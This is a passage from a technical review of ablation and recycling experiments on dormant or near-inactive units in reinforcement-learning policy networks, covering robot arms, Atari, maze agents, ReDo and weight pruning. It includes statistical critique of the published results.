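Dai and colleagues zeroed every filter in both convolutional layers, one at a time. If someone did this for the 160 filters of the Atari network and none of them mattered, a threshold of 0.05 could still flag as many as eight by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0003. A filter with 11 losses and no gains would then not qualify, but one with 13 losses and no gains would. If the researcher had planned to test only the 32 first-layer filters, the threshold would be 0.0016, and 11 losses would be enough.

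If a policy always takes its highest-scoring action, filters that were silent throughout the original run don't need a closed-loop test on the same starts. Excluding them before looking at any results reduces the number of tests.

Choosing the filter with the largest drop also exaggerates its importance, because the largest drop is usually partly luck. Dai and colleagues give a before-and-after figure for only one of the Jaco network's dead-looking filters. If they chose it for its large drop, the 9-point drop is probably an overestimate. Retesting the chosen filter on new targets would remove this bias.

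### A procedure for one suspect filter

For a single filter that looks dead, these tests are best done in the following order, because each result affects how to read the next.

1. **Calculate the bound.** Find the largest sum that the filter's weights, bias and input range allow. If it is zero or less, the filter is dead and the procedure ends.

2. **Record its activity.** Run the unaltered policy on the test starts and store the filter's output at every position and step. If it is always zero, skip to step 5. Otherwise, calculate its range, its average at each position and the share of frames on which it is active.

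3. **Replace it with its average.** Use the average at each position, first on the recorded frames and then in a closed-loop test from the same starts. If performance falls, check where the actions first changed. Changes on frames where the filter was active suggest that the policy uses its response. Changes only where it was silent suggest that the added average did the damage.

4. **Replace it with zero.** Apply the zero after the ReLU and use the same starts. If performance falls now but did not fall in step 3, the policy probably needed a constant offset or a fixed pattern. If neither replacement has an effect, repeat both after removing filters with similar outputs, since one of them may have been covering for it. The published result for the almost black filter comes from this step alone, so it can't distinguish a missing constant from lost information about the scene.

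5. **Change the inputs.** Dim the light, move the camera or add a distracting object, and record the filter again. If it has become active, compare the original policy with one in which the filter stays at its ordinary average for each position. For a filter that was silent before, that average is zero. Both policies must face the changed scene, because comparing the altered policy there with the original in the ordinary scene would mix the effect of the filter with the effect of the light or camera.

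## What happened when quiet units were removed

Dai and colleagues trained five networks in each of eight conditions and kept the best from each. In these eight networks, they zeroed every convolutional filter, one at a time. They tested the Fetch arm on 80 targets and the Jaco arm on 125, half of its usual 250 and all in one plane. They ran the whole series twice for each network, once with the simulator's plain visuals and once with random noise added to every camera image.

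### Removing filters from the robot arms

Removing any one filter barely changed the Fetch arm's success rate. For the Jaco arm, the effect varied by filter, which Dai and colleagues attributed to the harder task. Effects also varied more in the first layer than in the second, because removing a few of the first-layer filters had a large effect, while removing most of the others did not.

An earlier version of the paper reports an exception for Fetch. In the network trained with joint readings and without domain randomisation, removing a single first-layer filter raised the failure rate to 40%. The filter probably helped locate the target. The later version does not mention this result, so it may come from a network that the later tests did not include.

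The two versions also reach different conclusions about whether domain randomisation makes filters more redundant, so that others can cover for a missing one. The earlier version took it as a sign of redundancy that randomised networks still reached more targets than the other networks after a removal in the noisy test. The later version notes that the randomised networks were already better in noise before any removal. For example, if removing a filter lowers one network's success from 90% to 85% and another's from 60% to 55%, the first still reaches more targets, but both lose five points. The randomised networks were no more redundant when redundancy was measured by how much success varied from one removal to the next.

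Some removals raised the success rate, but only when the unaltered network was performing below its best, which happened only in tests that differed from its training. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks had partly overfitted to their training conditions, so some filters were a hindrance elsewhere. Another, simpler reason is that a network that already reaches nearly every target has little room to improve, so removing a filter could noticeably help only where the starting rate was low.

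### Which test started at 81%

The almost black filter belongs to the Jaco network trained with both domain randomisation and joint readings. The published figures for that condition are inconsistent with a starting rate of 81%.

With plain visuals, the five networks in this condition reached 99.1% of their targets on average. Each had 250 targets, so together they missed about 11 of 1,250. A network that starts at 81% on 125 targets misses about 24. The drop from 81% to 72% therefore can't come from this network's test with plain visuals, unless that test differed from the standard one in some other way.

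| Network (both trained with domain randomisation) | Test | Published success rate | Could it start at 81%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With joint readings | Plain visuals | 99.1% on average | No |
| With joint readings | Noisy images | 89.6% on average | Only if nearly all its misses fall in the tested half of the grid |
| Without joint readings | Plain visuals | 65% on average, about 80% for the best network | Yes |

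In the noisy test, an average network with joint readings missed about 26 of 250 targets. To start at 81%, it would have to miss 24 of the 125 targets in the tested plane and only two of the other 125. That is possible if one plane is much harder to reach than the other.

The starting success rate fits the network without joint readings better, since its best version failed on about 20% of targets with plain visuals. But Dai and colleagues write in their discussion that removing supposedly dead units made performance worse in the network with joint readings. The earlier version of the paper also says that the network without joint readings was the only Jaco network that did not have several dead-looking filters. Their plot of all the removals marks each network's unaltered success rate with a bar, so it can be used to check whether the network with joint readings starts near 81% in noise.

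Either way, the test used a kind of image that was absent from the network's training. The network with joint readings was never trained on noisy images, and the network without joint readings was never trained on plain visuals. At most, the 9-point drop is evidence that the filter matters when the images are unusual, not that it matters under training conditions.

Noise could even create the effect, because a filter that contributes nothing on clean images can activate often on noisy ones. Filter B, whose four weights are all −0.1, is only just silent on a bright scene where every pixel is 0.8, with a sum of −0.02. If each pixel also receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.25 × √4 = 0.05, and the filter switches on at about a third of positions.

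### Chance, darkness or a missing constant

How much of the drop could be due to chance also depends on the test. With plain visuals and fixed starting positions, only the filter differs between runs. But if each run has fresh noise, the arm would reach a somewhat different set of targets every time, even with all its filters in place.

The two success rates differ by about 1.7 standard errors if treated as independent samples. That would be weak evidence even for a filter picked in advance, and Dai and colleagues tested every filter. If 20 filters had no effect and each was compared with the same unaltered run, the probability that at least one would show a drop this large is roughly one in three. With five such filters, it is about one in six. These figures assume that each target is an independent draw, so they overstate the role of chance if most targets are always easy or always hard.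 Still, a single drop of this size in a noisy test would not be surprising.

A nine-point drop in success rate is better judged against the effects of removing other filters in the same network. It stands out if most removals in that test changed the rate by one or two points, but not if several changed it by nine points in either direction. Some removals in the noisy test raised the success rate, so interpreting a single drop requires checking the spread in both directions.

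If the drop is real, the filter isn't dead, and an explanation has to account for the picture as well as the drop. Two candidates account only for the drop:

- **A constant output.** Zeroing it would take away an offset that later layers rely on. But the search that made the pictures divides each gradient by its length, so a filter with tiny weights gets as clear a picture as one with large weights. Filter C, which is nearly constant, would show its pattern of light and dark.
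- **A small output with large outgoing weights.** This would make a near-inactive filter important, but outgoing weights play no part in the search, so they can't turn a picture black.

A filter that responds to dark areas could explain both the picture and the drop, and so could an edge detector that is always on and has mostly negative weights. Either could also have a small or nearly constant output, so the explanations overlap.

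A little independent evidence supports a role for brightness. In the earlier version of the paper, the Jaco network with both domain randomisation and joint readings lost more performance than any other Jaco network when the main light was dimmed. A filter that responds to darkness might help later filters correct for overall brightness in scenes whose colours keep changing, and dimming the light would then disrupt that correction. This is a guess, and many other filters also respond to brightness.

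Dai and colleagues don't report the filter's activity or a test that replaced its output with its average, so the published evidence can't distinguish between these possibilities. If the drop is real, the most likely explanation seems to be that the filter responds to darkness, because that accounts for the picture without further assumptions. Chance remains a serious alternative explanation for the drop.

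For comparison, they also froze each network's memory at its average state, which removed all memory of earlier images. In the condition with domain randomisation and joint readings, this lowered average success on plain visuals from 99.1% to 74.6%, a drop of about 25 points, compared with nine for removing the single filter.

### Zeroing every quiet unit in Pong

Norton's Atari policies provide a more direct test, because Norton selected units by their activity and removed all the quiet ones together. The units are fully connected and come after convolutional filters that stayed random and untrained ("frozen"). In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, three policies trained with the same recipe had 5, 7 and 11 active units in a first fully connected layer of 64. They scored +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7. Zeroing the 59, 57 or 53 quiet units left these scores nearly unchanged, while zeroing the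 active ones lowered all three scores to −21.

Norton gives exact scores for another set of Pong policies:

| Filters | Active units (of 64) | Unaltered score | Quiet units zeroed | Active units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3 | +15.2 | +14.8 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 1 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 2 | −3.8 | −4.3 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 2 | −5.2 | −5.5 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 1 | −11.5 | −10.9 | −21.0 |
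| Frozen | 1 | −11.2 | −11.6 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +19.7 | +19.6 | −21.0 |

The largest change after zeroing the quiet units was 1.1 points, and one policy improved slightly. In the last row there were no quiet units to remove, so the 0.1 difference there is variation between runs.

This is the clearest evidence that quiet units can be useless to a finished policy, even when they make up more than 90% of a layer. It also fits the arithmetic, since removing a unit that is off on every screen can't change anything. Norton suggests that the quiet units became inert because they could extract no more useful information from the random filters' output, but acknowledges that the exact mechanism is unproven.

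Norton concludes that the inactive units are "truly inert", which is a stronger claim than the scores support. Average scores in comparable policies had standard errors between 0.1 and 1.4 points, so a loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed. A quiet unit might also occasionally change an action without affecting the score.

The crash to −21 after removing the active units is much weaker evidence than it looks. When a policy loses all 64 units of a layer, the next layer gets the same input on every screen, and the policy repeats one action for the whole game. Any policy would fail this test in Pong, so the result doesn't show how much each unit contributes in the trained network in the last row. Nearly the same is true of the frozen networks, because when the other units are silent, zeroing the few active ones also leaves the layer with no information about the screen. The crash shows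 that the policy needed some of that information, but the evidence that the quiet units weren't supplying it comes from zeroing the quiet units.

The same weakness affects Norton's claim that the division between needed and unneeded units is in place long before the policy learns to play. Norton based this claim on zeroing the active units in 47 saved copies of the three policies from different stages of training. Every copy then scored −21, including the earliest, saved after 5 million steps. But after 5 million steps, two of the three policies scored −21.0 with all their units intact, so no removal could have lowered their scores. The counts of active units are better evidence of an early division, because they settled at 11, 7 and 5 within 15 to 30 million steps and then hardly changed.

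Removing the active units had a similar effect in Breakout. Three frozen-filter policies, each with about 20 to 24 active units, scored between 221 and 351 before the removal and about 2 after it.

These experiments didn't test quiet units in a network whose layers were all trained in the ordinary way, since the trained Pong networks had hardly any in this layer. They also didn't test filters. A fixed random filter can't adapt to the later layers, whereas the robot arm's filters and later layers were trained together.

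### Active units that do nothing in Freeway

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, pressing "up" on every frame scores about 22. Most of the policies below score close to that. If a policy only presses "up", removing its active units may affect its score as little as removing its quiet ones.

| Filters | Active units in first fully connected layer | Unaltered score | First layer's active units zeroed | Second layer's active units zeroed |
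|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Frozen | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| Frozen | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Frozen | 0 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| Trained | 12 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained | 57 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| Trained | 62 | 30–31 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy with no active units runs on its biases alone. Removing active units leaves this policy unchanged, yet its measured score moved from 21.1 to 21.5, so differences of half a point between columns are probably noise.

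In the trained policy with 12 active units, removing all 12 did not change the score. Neither activity nor inactivity therefore proves whether a unit is useful. Norton calls active units that can be removed without effect vestigial, and argues that counts of active units should be backed up by a removal test.

Norton classes the frozen-filter policies with five and two active units differently. Removing those units cut the score to zero, so Norton treats them as carrying information the policy needs. But both policies score about what pressing "up" all the time would earn, so their active units might instead be on for every screen and supply a constant push towards "up". Without that push, the remaining biases may favour another action, so that the chicken never crosses.

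The policy with five active units supports this reading. Zeroing the active units in its first layer reduced the score to 0, but zeroing those in its second layer raised it to 22.4. In both cases the policy can no longer respond to the screen, so the scores probably differ because the remaining biases favour different actions. Replacing the five units with their average outputs would settle the matter. Only the last policy in the table clearly uses the screen, because it scores well above 22.

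This result is ambiguous in the same way as the robot arm result, but the effect is much larger. The fall from 20.8 to zero is clearly not due to chance, but it doesn't show that the policy got any information about the traffic from these units.

### A unit that looked uninformative

A unit can also look useless by a measure other than activity and still matter to the policy. In a frozen-filter Pong policy with three active units, Norton used the Fisher ratio to measure how well each unit separated the actions "up", "down" and "stay". The ratio compares the differences between a unit's average outputs for the different actions with the spread of its outputs within each action. Two units had ratios of 0.72 and 0.80. The third had a ratio of 0.014, but zeroing it lowered the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

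Norton explains the drop in performance by saying that the unit encodes value, since its output rises and falls with the network's estimate of future reward. This describes the unit but can't explain the drop, because the value estimate doesn't affect the actions of a finished policy. The drop must come through the unit's connections to the policy branch.

This could happen if the unit's output helps to interpret another unit's. Suppose that when the ball is near, unit P outputs 3 if the right action is "up" and 2 if it is "stay". When the ball is far away, those outputs are 2 and 1. Unit Q outputs 2 when the ball is near and 1 when it is far, whatever the right action is. The difference P − Q is then 1 for "up" and 0 for "stay" at either distance. Q alone doesn't distinguish the actions, but without it an output of 2 from P could mean either one. The unit in Norton's policy may also supply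 an offset, and replacing its output with its average would show whether it does.

A blank picture and a low Fisher ratio both describe a filter in isolation. They don't show how later layers use its output in combination with the outputs of other filters.

### How often removing any unit matters

If removing a quiet unit changes nothing, we may learn little about quiet units, because removing an active one might change nothing either. Meyes and colleagues showed how large this problem can be in controllers for pole and pendulum tasks. They removed blocks of units, regardless of activity, from fully connected policy networks that received a few measurements, such as the pole's angle, instead of images.

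In the task of balancing a pole that starts upright, removing any 120 of the first layer's 400 units had no effect, and removing half the layer generally made no difference. Removing the layer's quietest 100 units would therefore almost certainly have had no effect. That result would not show that quiet units matter less than others, because removing 100 units at random would have had no effect either.

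In the other two tasks, which involve swinging a pole or pendulum up from below, most removals of 120 first-layer units lowered the return, though a few had little effect and some raised it. Removing second-layer units badly hurt performance in both tasks where the agent moves a cart, including the balancing task, but usually did little harm in the task without a cart. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. However, there were only three tasks and one network per task, so other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern just as well.

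Removing fewer units was mostly harmless, even in the harder cart task. Removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 from the first layer caused outright failure, but removing most of the other blocks of 20 left the return close to normal.

The researchers also looked for a feature of the surviving units that would predict failure. They correlated each unit's activity with the action over an episode, and compared these correlations before and after a removal. Removing units 100 to 119 made the remaining units' correlations stronger and more varied, which fitted their idea that a robust network does not rely on specialised units. Removing units 270 to 289 was just as damaging, but the correlations were weak and uniform afterwards. In the pendulum task, strong and varied correlations went with high returns. Because the pattern changes direction between tasks, and even between two blocks in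 the same layer, it can't be used to predict which units are safe to remove.

Meyes and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in image classifiers, units that are easy to interpret are not necessarily more important than others. This is only background, since those networks were not policies, but it is another reason not to assume that a filter is important because its picture is clear.

A fair test of quietness would therefore repeatedly remove equal numbers of quiet and active units and compare the losses in performance. Norton's Pong policies come close to this test. The numbers removed were unequal, but that strengthens the contrast, because removing 59 quiet units did nothing and removing only five active ones ruined the policy. In the robot arms, the fair comparison is between the almost black filter and other first-layer filters. Most of those mattered little, so it would have been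 unremarkable if removing the almost black filter had changed nothing.

### Maze policies and components that are exactly zero

Apart from the robot arms, results for convolutional policies come mainly from maze-solving agents. In the policy Oozeer and colleagues studied, each output channel is the product of two convolutions, which they split into parts called eigenfilters. Keeping only the two strongest parts of every output channel, in all convolutional layers at once, preserved the policy's normal performance. With one part per channel, the agent still solved the mazes but took some wrong turns, and with none it failed.

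It would be natural to conclude that the network contains a great many nearly useless parts, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. Each part is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, multiplied by a number that gives its strength. A product of two sums can always be written with just two squares:

uv = (u + v)²/4 − (u − v)²/4.

When the policy is split up one output channel at a time, at most two parts can have nonzero strength, and the paper's plot of strengths shows only two. All the other parts are exactly zero on every input, like strictly dead filters, so removing them can't change the policy. The full recovery with two parts therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't measure how much of the network is redundant. The result with one part is informative because the mouse still reached the cheese with half of each channel's working parts missing.

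In the fully connected layer that produces the action scores, many parts had strengths well above zero. Oozeer and colleagues kept only one part per action in that layer, and the success rate was still near 100%. The discarded parts had contributed to the scores, but the policy didn't need them, at least as measured by success rate.

The mouse could still solve the mazes without the last convolutional layer, possibly because that layer appears to lie inside a residual block. If it does, the block's shortcut connection still carried most of the necessary information to later layers, however active the removed layer had been.

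### When zero is itself a signal

In all these tests, the experimenters assumed that a zero meant a unit contributed nothing. A policy for the game Heist shows why this assumption needs checking. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town and describes a network with five convolutional layers that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem.

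Several channels in the agent's last convolutional layer had strongly negative values over the parts of the maze it had yet to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around it rose to near zero. One channel's average over the map went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. These values are from before any ReLU, since a ReLU's output can't be negative. In such a channel, a value near zero seems to mean that nothing is left to collect, so anyone who looked only at the end of an episode might think the channel was idle.

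The experimenters built a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks. They set the channels' values to zero over three of the arms and left the fourth unchanged. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It kept avoiding the zeroed arms when the objects in them changed places, so the effect depended on the location and not on the object.

Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of any zeroed region. Dropping a single channel from this set reduced the rate of successful avoidance by up to 25%. The channels therefore share this role, and zeroing one channel at a time might have shown only small effects. The Heist policy used the same channels for all four objects, at different levels of activity, whereas the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found were specific to one object.

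The negative values themselves may not guide the agent. If the next step in the network is a ReLU, it turns them into zeros anyway, so setting them to zero beforehand changes nothing. The agent's change of direction must then come from positive values that the experimenters erased in the same regions. Zeroing the negative and positive values in separate tests would show which ones affect the agent's direction. Most of the results also come from one saved copy of one network, and the roles of individual channels shifted between copies from different stages of training.

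## Evidence from changing units during training

A silent filter contributes nothing to a finished policy on the images where it is silent. During training, it also takes up a place that a working filter could fill. Experiments that change units while the agent is still learning therefore test whether quiet units limit what the network can learn. Most of these experiments used value networks, and many treated filters and fully connected units alike.

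### Removing dormant units while the agent learns

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN agents on DemonAttack and Asterix and permanently removed any unit they found dormant during training. These agents scored as well as agents that kept all their units. Removing dormant units from SAC's fully connected policy and value networks every 200,000 steps of a million-step run did not lower its scores either.

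Both tests used a threshold of τ = 0, so they removed only units that output zero on every input in a batch. Removing such a unit can't change the network's output on those inputs. The tests do provide evidence about later training, because the removed units could no longer revive and the agents did just as well without them. The agents also lost any rare activity that the batch had missed. For example, a unit that is on for 2% of images would look silent in about 27% of batches of 64 independent images, the batch size used to score DQN's units.

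Because of the threshold, the tests give no information about near-inactive units. They also don't show that removing a unit from a finished policy is safe, because training continued after each removal and the remaining units could adjust. In contrast, Dai and colleagues zeroed the almost black filter in the robot arm's policy without further training.

The pruning tests also don't show that dormancy is harmless, because neither the pruned nor the unpruned agents were using the dormant units. Finding out what those units could have contributed requires reactivating them.

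### Recycling units instead of removing them

Sokar and colleagues proposed a method for this called ReDo, short for recycling dormant neurons. In DQN, it works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 training steps, run a batch of 64 inputs through the network and calculate the dormancy score of every unit in every layer.
2. Give each unit at or below the threshold new random incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
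3. Set the unit's outgoing weights to zero and continue training.

For a first-layer Atari filter, step 2 replaces 256 weights and step 3 sets 1,024 to zero.

At τ = 0, recycling leaves the network's output on the batch unchanged. The unit adds nothing before the reset because its output is zero, and nothing afterwards because its outgoing weights are zero, even if it becomes active. At τ = 0.1, recycling removes a small contribution. For example, a unit with an average output of 0.05 in a layer that averages 0.5 has a score of 0.1. If its outgoing weight is 0.4, resetting it lowers the next layer's sum by 0.02 on average.

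The new unit starts to learn in two stages because its outgoing weight starts at zero. If the unit outputs 0.5 on some image and the next layer's error signal is 0.2, the gradient for the outgoing weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the next update can move that weight away from zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is still zero at this point, because the error signal reaches them through the outgoing weight. They can learn once the outgoing weight is no longer zero.

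Setting the outgoing weights randomly would let both the incoming and outgoing weights learn immediately, but it would also disturb the network's output. When Sokar and colleagues tried this on five games, the agents scored lower.

Giving a unit new incoming weights doesn't guarantee that it will become active. In a layer like the one Norton studied in Pong, where a unit with random weights rarely distinguishes between screens, ReDo would have to redraw the weights of many units more than once.

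A threshold of 0.1 gave better scores than 0 or 0.025, although Sokar and colleagues used 0.025 for DQN at its default replay ratio. This is indirect evidence that, across the network, replacing near-inactive units helped more than losing their small outputs hurt. Some of these units may still have been valuable.

### Results on Atari games

The main comparison covered 17 Atari games, with five runs per game. At a replay ratio of 1, four times the default, DQN with ReDo scored higher than DQN alone, with weight decay, or with a periodic reset of a layer near the output. Performance without ReDo collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, but agents trained with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also helped at high replay ratios when Sokar and colleagues replaced DQN's convolutional layers with the deeper Impala encoder, and when they used DrQ(ε) on 26 games.

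Another comparison held the total number of updates constant to separate the effect of reusing data from that of training more. Agents with a replay ratio of 0.25 trained on 10 million frames, and agents with a ratio of 1 trained on 2.5 million. The higher ratio lowered the score without ReDo, but with ReDo the second group scored almost as well as the first on a quarter of the frames. Extra updates alone therefore can't explain why high replay ratios hurt DQN, although the agents trained on fewer frames also had less varied data.

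Other remedies helped less than ReDo. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter improved scores at a replay ratio of 1, but ReDo at the usual learning rate did better. A network with layers four times as wide still scored far below an ordinary-width network with ReDo.

ReDo did not improve SAC at its normal size. Sokar and colleagues suggest that its networks already had more units than the simulated bodies needed. When they halved the width of the networks for one body, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without. The reported spreads were 648 and 953, so this only weakly supports their explanation.

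They also tested whether it matters which units are recycled. Every 1,000 steps, they recycled a preset share of units, which fell from 10% to zero over training, and chose either the least active, the most active or random units. Recycling the most active or random units made performance collapse.

The collapse under random replacement shows that the choice of units matters, but not that the dormant units were harmful. If each check replaces a random 10% of units, only about 35% of the original units survive ten checks (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the network repeatedly loses what it has learned. Replacing only dormant units avoids most of that damage. Adding fresh units while leaving the dormant ones in place would be a more informative control.

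Plasticity injection, which Klein and colleagues describe in their survey, comes close to such a control. It freezes the existing network and adds the difference between two new copies of part of it:

Q = old estimate + new trainable copy − new frozen copy.

The two new copies start out identical, so their outputs cancel and the overall output is unchanged at first. If the agent then improves substantially, lost learning ability was holding it back. But the method replaces the whole trainable part, so it can't show how much of that lost ability was due to dormant units.

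### Can a network with dormant units learn something new?

To test later learning more directly, Sokar and colleagues took a DQN that had trained on 40 million frames of DemonAttack at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant units. They then trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better DQN (distillation). The targets were fixed, so the network no longer had to follow its own changing estimates. They also trained a network with fresh random weights in the same way.

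The fresh network improved steadily, and its number of dormant units stayed stable. The pretrained network got worse, even though it had already learned to play the game, and its number of dormant units kept rising.

This is good evidence that the pretrained network had lost some ability to learn, but not that dormant units were the reason, because the two networks differed in all their weights. A shortage of working units would explain a poor fit, but not why the fit kept getting worse. More units dying could explain the worsening, but so could unstable training that both damaged the fit and killed units. Running the same test on two copies of the pretrained network, with dormant units recycled in only one, would isolate the effect of dormant units much better.

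### Removing 95% of the weights

Agents can also improve when they lose most of their weights during training. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, gradually deleted the smallest weights of DQN and Rainbow. If u is the progress through the pruning period, from 0 to 1, and s is the final share of deleted weights, the share deleted so far is

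s × [1 − (1 − u)³].

Pruning began 20% of the way into training and stopped at 80%, and the remaining weights kept learning throughout. When the target was to prune 95% of the weights, about 83% of all weights had been removed halfway through training.

In a DQN with a triple-width Impala encoder, deleting 90% or 95% of the weights improved scores by 33%, and deleting 99% did not lower them. Across the widths tested, pruned networks reached scores about 60% above those of the ordinary unpruned network for DQN and 50% above for Rainbow. With the smaller convolutional network of Mnih and colleagues, pruning helped Rainbow but made little difference to DQN. In SAC, pruning helped on two of five tasks.

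The 95% figure is relative to an enlarged network. Tripling the number of filters in two successive layers multiplies the weights between them by nine, so keeping 5% of those weights leaves 45% of the original number.

Sparse weights are also different from dead units. A Pong policy with three live units out of 64 in its first fully connected layer uses 3 × 3,136 = 9,408 of that layer's incoming weights. Deleting 95% of the layer's weights would leave a similar number, about 10,000, but these could be spread over all 64 units, about 157 each, and every unit could still be active.

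Deleting the smallest weights doesn't necessarily target dead filters either. Filter A from the earlier examples is dead, with weights of −0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while filter B is live, with four weights of −0.1. Deleting the five smallest of these eight weights would remove all four of B's and only one of A's. B would then output its bias of 0.3 on every image, and A would still be dead. The finding that an agent can lose 95% of its weights therefore doesn't imply that 95% of its filters were idle.

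Pruning is still relevant to the dispute over dormant units because it can reduce their number without selecting them. In the four games that Obando-Ceron and colleagues analysed, pruned networks had fewer dormant units, smaller weights and less variable value estimates. They also outscored networks with ReDo, which does select dormant units, at every width tested.

The final pattern of connections wasn't enough to produce the benefit. An agent retrained with only the surviving connections, reset to their original starting values, did worse than the unpruned network.

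### Filters or fully connected units

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found few dormant units in the convolutional layers and many in the fully connected layers of a Rainbow network with every layer four times its usual width. Widening only the first fully connected layer, until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one, lowered scores about as much as widening every layer.

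They traced the problem to the connection between the last filter maps and that layer. Pruning only this connection worked better than pruning the whole network. Replacing each map with its average also improved scores and reduced dormancy. In the network of Mnih and colleagues, averaging would shrink the connection from about 1.6 million weights (3,136 × 512) to about 33,000 (64 × 512).

This suggests another explanation for ReDo's success. An oversized connection may both disrupt learning and make units dormant, in which case recycling would address only one of its effects. However, averaging also discards where objects are within each map, so we can't attribute all of its benefits to easier training of the next layer.

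These results should be applied to filters with caution, because ReDo recycles units in every layer and its published comparisons don't separate the effects of recycling filters and fully connected units. In a network like this Rainbow agent's, most of the recycled units would be fully connected. This may not be true of every agent, since Trumpp and colleagues found many dormant units in some early convolutional layers of PPO agents.

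### Cause or symptom

One argument that dormancy itself impairs learning is that a ReLU unit that stays at zero receives no training signal, so the network has fewer units left to adapt. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found much weaker gradients in a network with many dormant units than in an ordinary one. The agent with many dormant units moved but never learned to run properly. Klein and colleagues write that ReDo helps DQN and DrQ particularly in games where dormant units are known to occur, as one would expect if dormancy impaired learning.

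Liu and colleagues varied the amount of inactivity by limiting how many units ReDo could reset while a simulated dog learned to walk. They used a version of ReDo that selects units by their gradient score. The four resulting agents had different shares of units with low gradients, and the larger the share, the worse the agent performed.

This is the most direct evidence for a causal effect, but the agents with more inactive units had also received fewer resets. A reset replaces old weights with fresh ones, which could help for reasons unrelated to inactivity. The method also reset the learned settings of the normalisation layers, which Liu and colleagues say improved performance in a way that needs further analysis.

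They also followed 1,000 units with low gradients from early in training, and none recovered. But inactivity isn't always permanent. In Norton's PPO agents with ordinary trained filters, the number of live units in the first fully connected layer fell to between 16 and 23 of 64 early in Pong training, then rose to 63 or 64 by the end without any resets. Meanwhile, the filters had brought the layer's inputs much closer to zero relative to their spread, but Norton did not test whether this revived the units.

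Several other experiments reduced dormancy without improving performance. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ReDo sometimes lowered the share of dormant units without a matching performance gain. Norton raised the number of live units in policies with frozen random filters, either by subtracting the average screen from every screen or by dividing the first fully connected layer's learning rate by 49.

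| Game | Change | Live units of 64, before and after | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Average screen subtracted | 3–6, then 59–63 | All agents reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps; none had in 50 million |
| Pong | Lower learning rate | 3–6, then 34–41 | No agent reached a score of 0 in 50 million steps; one of six had before |
| Breakout | Average screen subtracted | 9–26, then 30–37 | Faster early progress, but no clear change in average score |
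| Breakout | Lower learning rate | 9–26, then 36–46 | Lower average scores than in every run at the usual rate |

Having more live units was not enough to improve learning. But the lower learning rate may itself have slowed the agents, as Norton acknowledges, so those rows don't show that the extra units were useless. The success in Pong is ambiguous too, because subtracting the average screen changes the layer's inputs as well as the number of live units.

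Dormancy can also be high in a network that has never been trained. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared PPO with evolutionary algorithms on sequences of tasks. The share of dormant units rose from task to task in the PPO networks but stayed level in the evolved ones. Untrained networks of the same shape were as dormant as the evolved ones on the same inputs. A high share of dormant units therefore doesn't by itself show that training has damaged a network.

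Several other changes can impair learning at the same time. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two besides dormancy:

- **Outdated optimiser statistics.** Adam adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients. After the task changes, these averages may point the wrong way.
- **A falling effective learning rate.** As weights grow, a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. A step of 0.01 can turn a set of weights of length 1 by about 0.01 radians, but a set of length 10 by only 0.001.

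*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes another remedy, reweighting training samples instead of reviving units. *AltNet* (2025) concludes that the precise cause of lost learning ability is still unknown, and cites earlier work that found counterexamples to every proposed indicator of it.

Some remedies act on more than one of these problems. *Plasticine* (2025), a collection of methods for preserving learning ability, includes one that normalises each layer before its activation function and periodically rescales the weights to their original size. Normalising helps revive dormant ReLU units and rescaling keeps the effective learning rate from falling, so an improvement in score can't show which of the two mattered.

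ReDo's failures are also ambiguous. It performed poorly in Liu and colleagues' BRO-net agents, where low activity is a poor guide to low gradients. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports better results in teams of agents when ReDo chose units by a different criterion. These results are evidence against using low activity to choose units, but not against reviving units that really have stopped learning.

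The evidence suggests that dormant units play a limited causal role in DQN at high replay ratios. Recycling units at τ = 0 leaves the network's output on the batch unchanged, so any later benefit must come from what the fresh units learn or from their effect on the rest of training. But the success of weight pruning and averaging suggests that dormancy often results from a problem elsewhere in the network, and that correcting this problem can help more than repeatedly replacing the units.

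It is unknown how much this applies to filters in a policy like the robot arm's. One could test this by taking a partly trained copy of the Jaco network, recycling only its silent first-layer filters, and continuing to train it alongside an unaltered copy. Success on ordinary scenes would be a poor measure, because networks with joint readings and domain randomisation already reached 99.1% of targets there. Training both copies on a new task, such as reaching with the camera in a different position, would show whether the silent filters had limited what the arm could learn.
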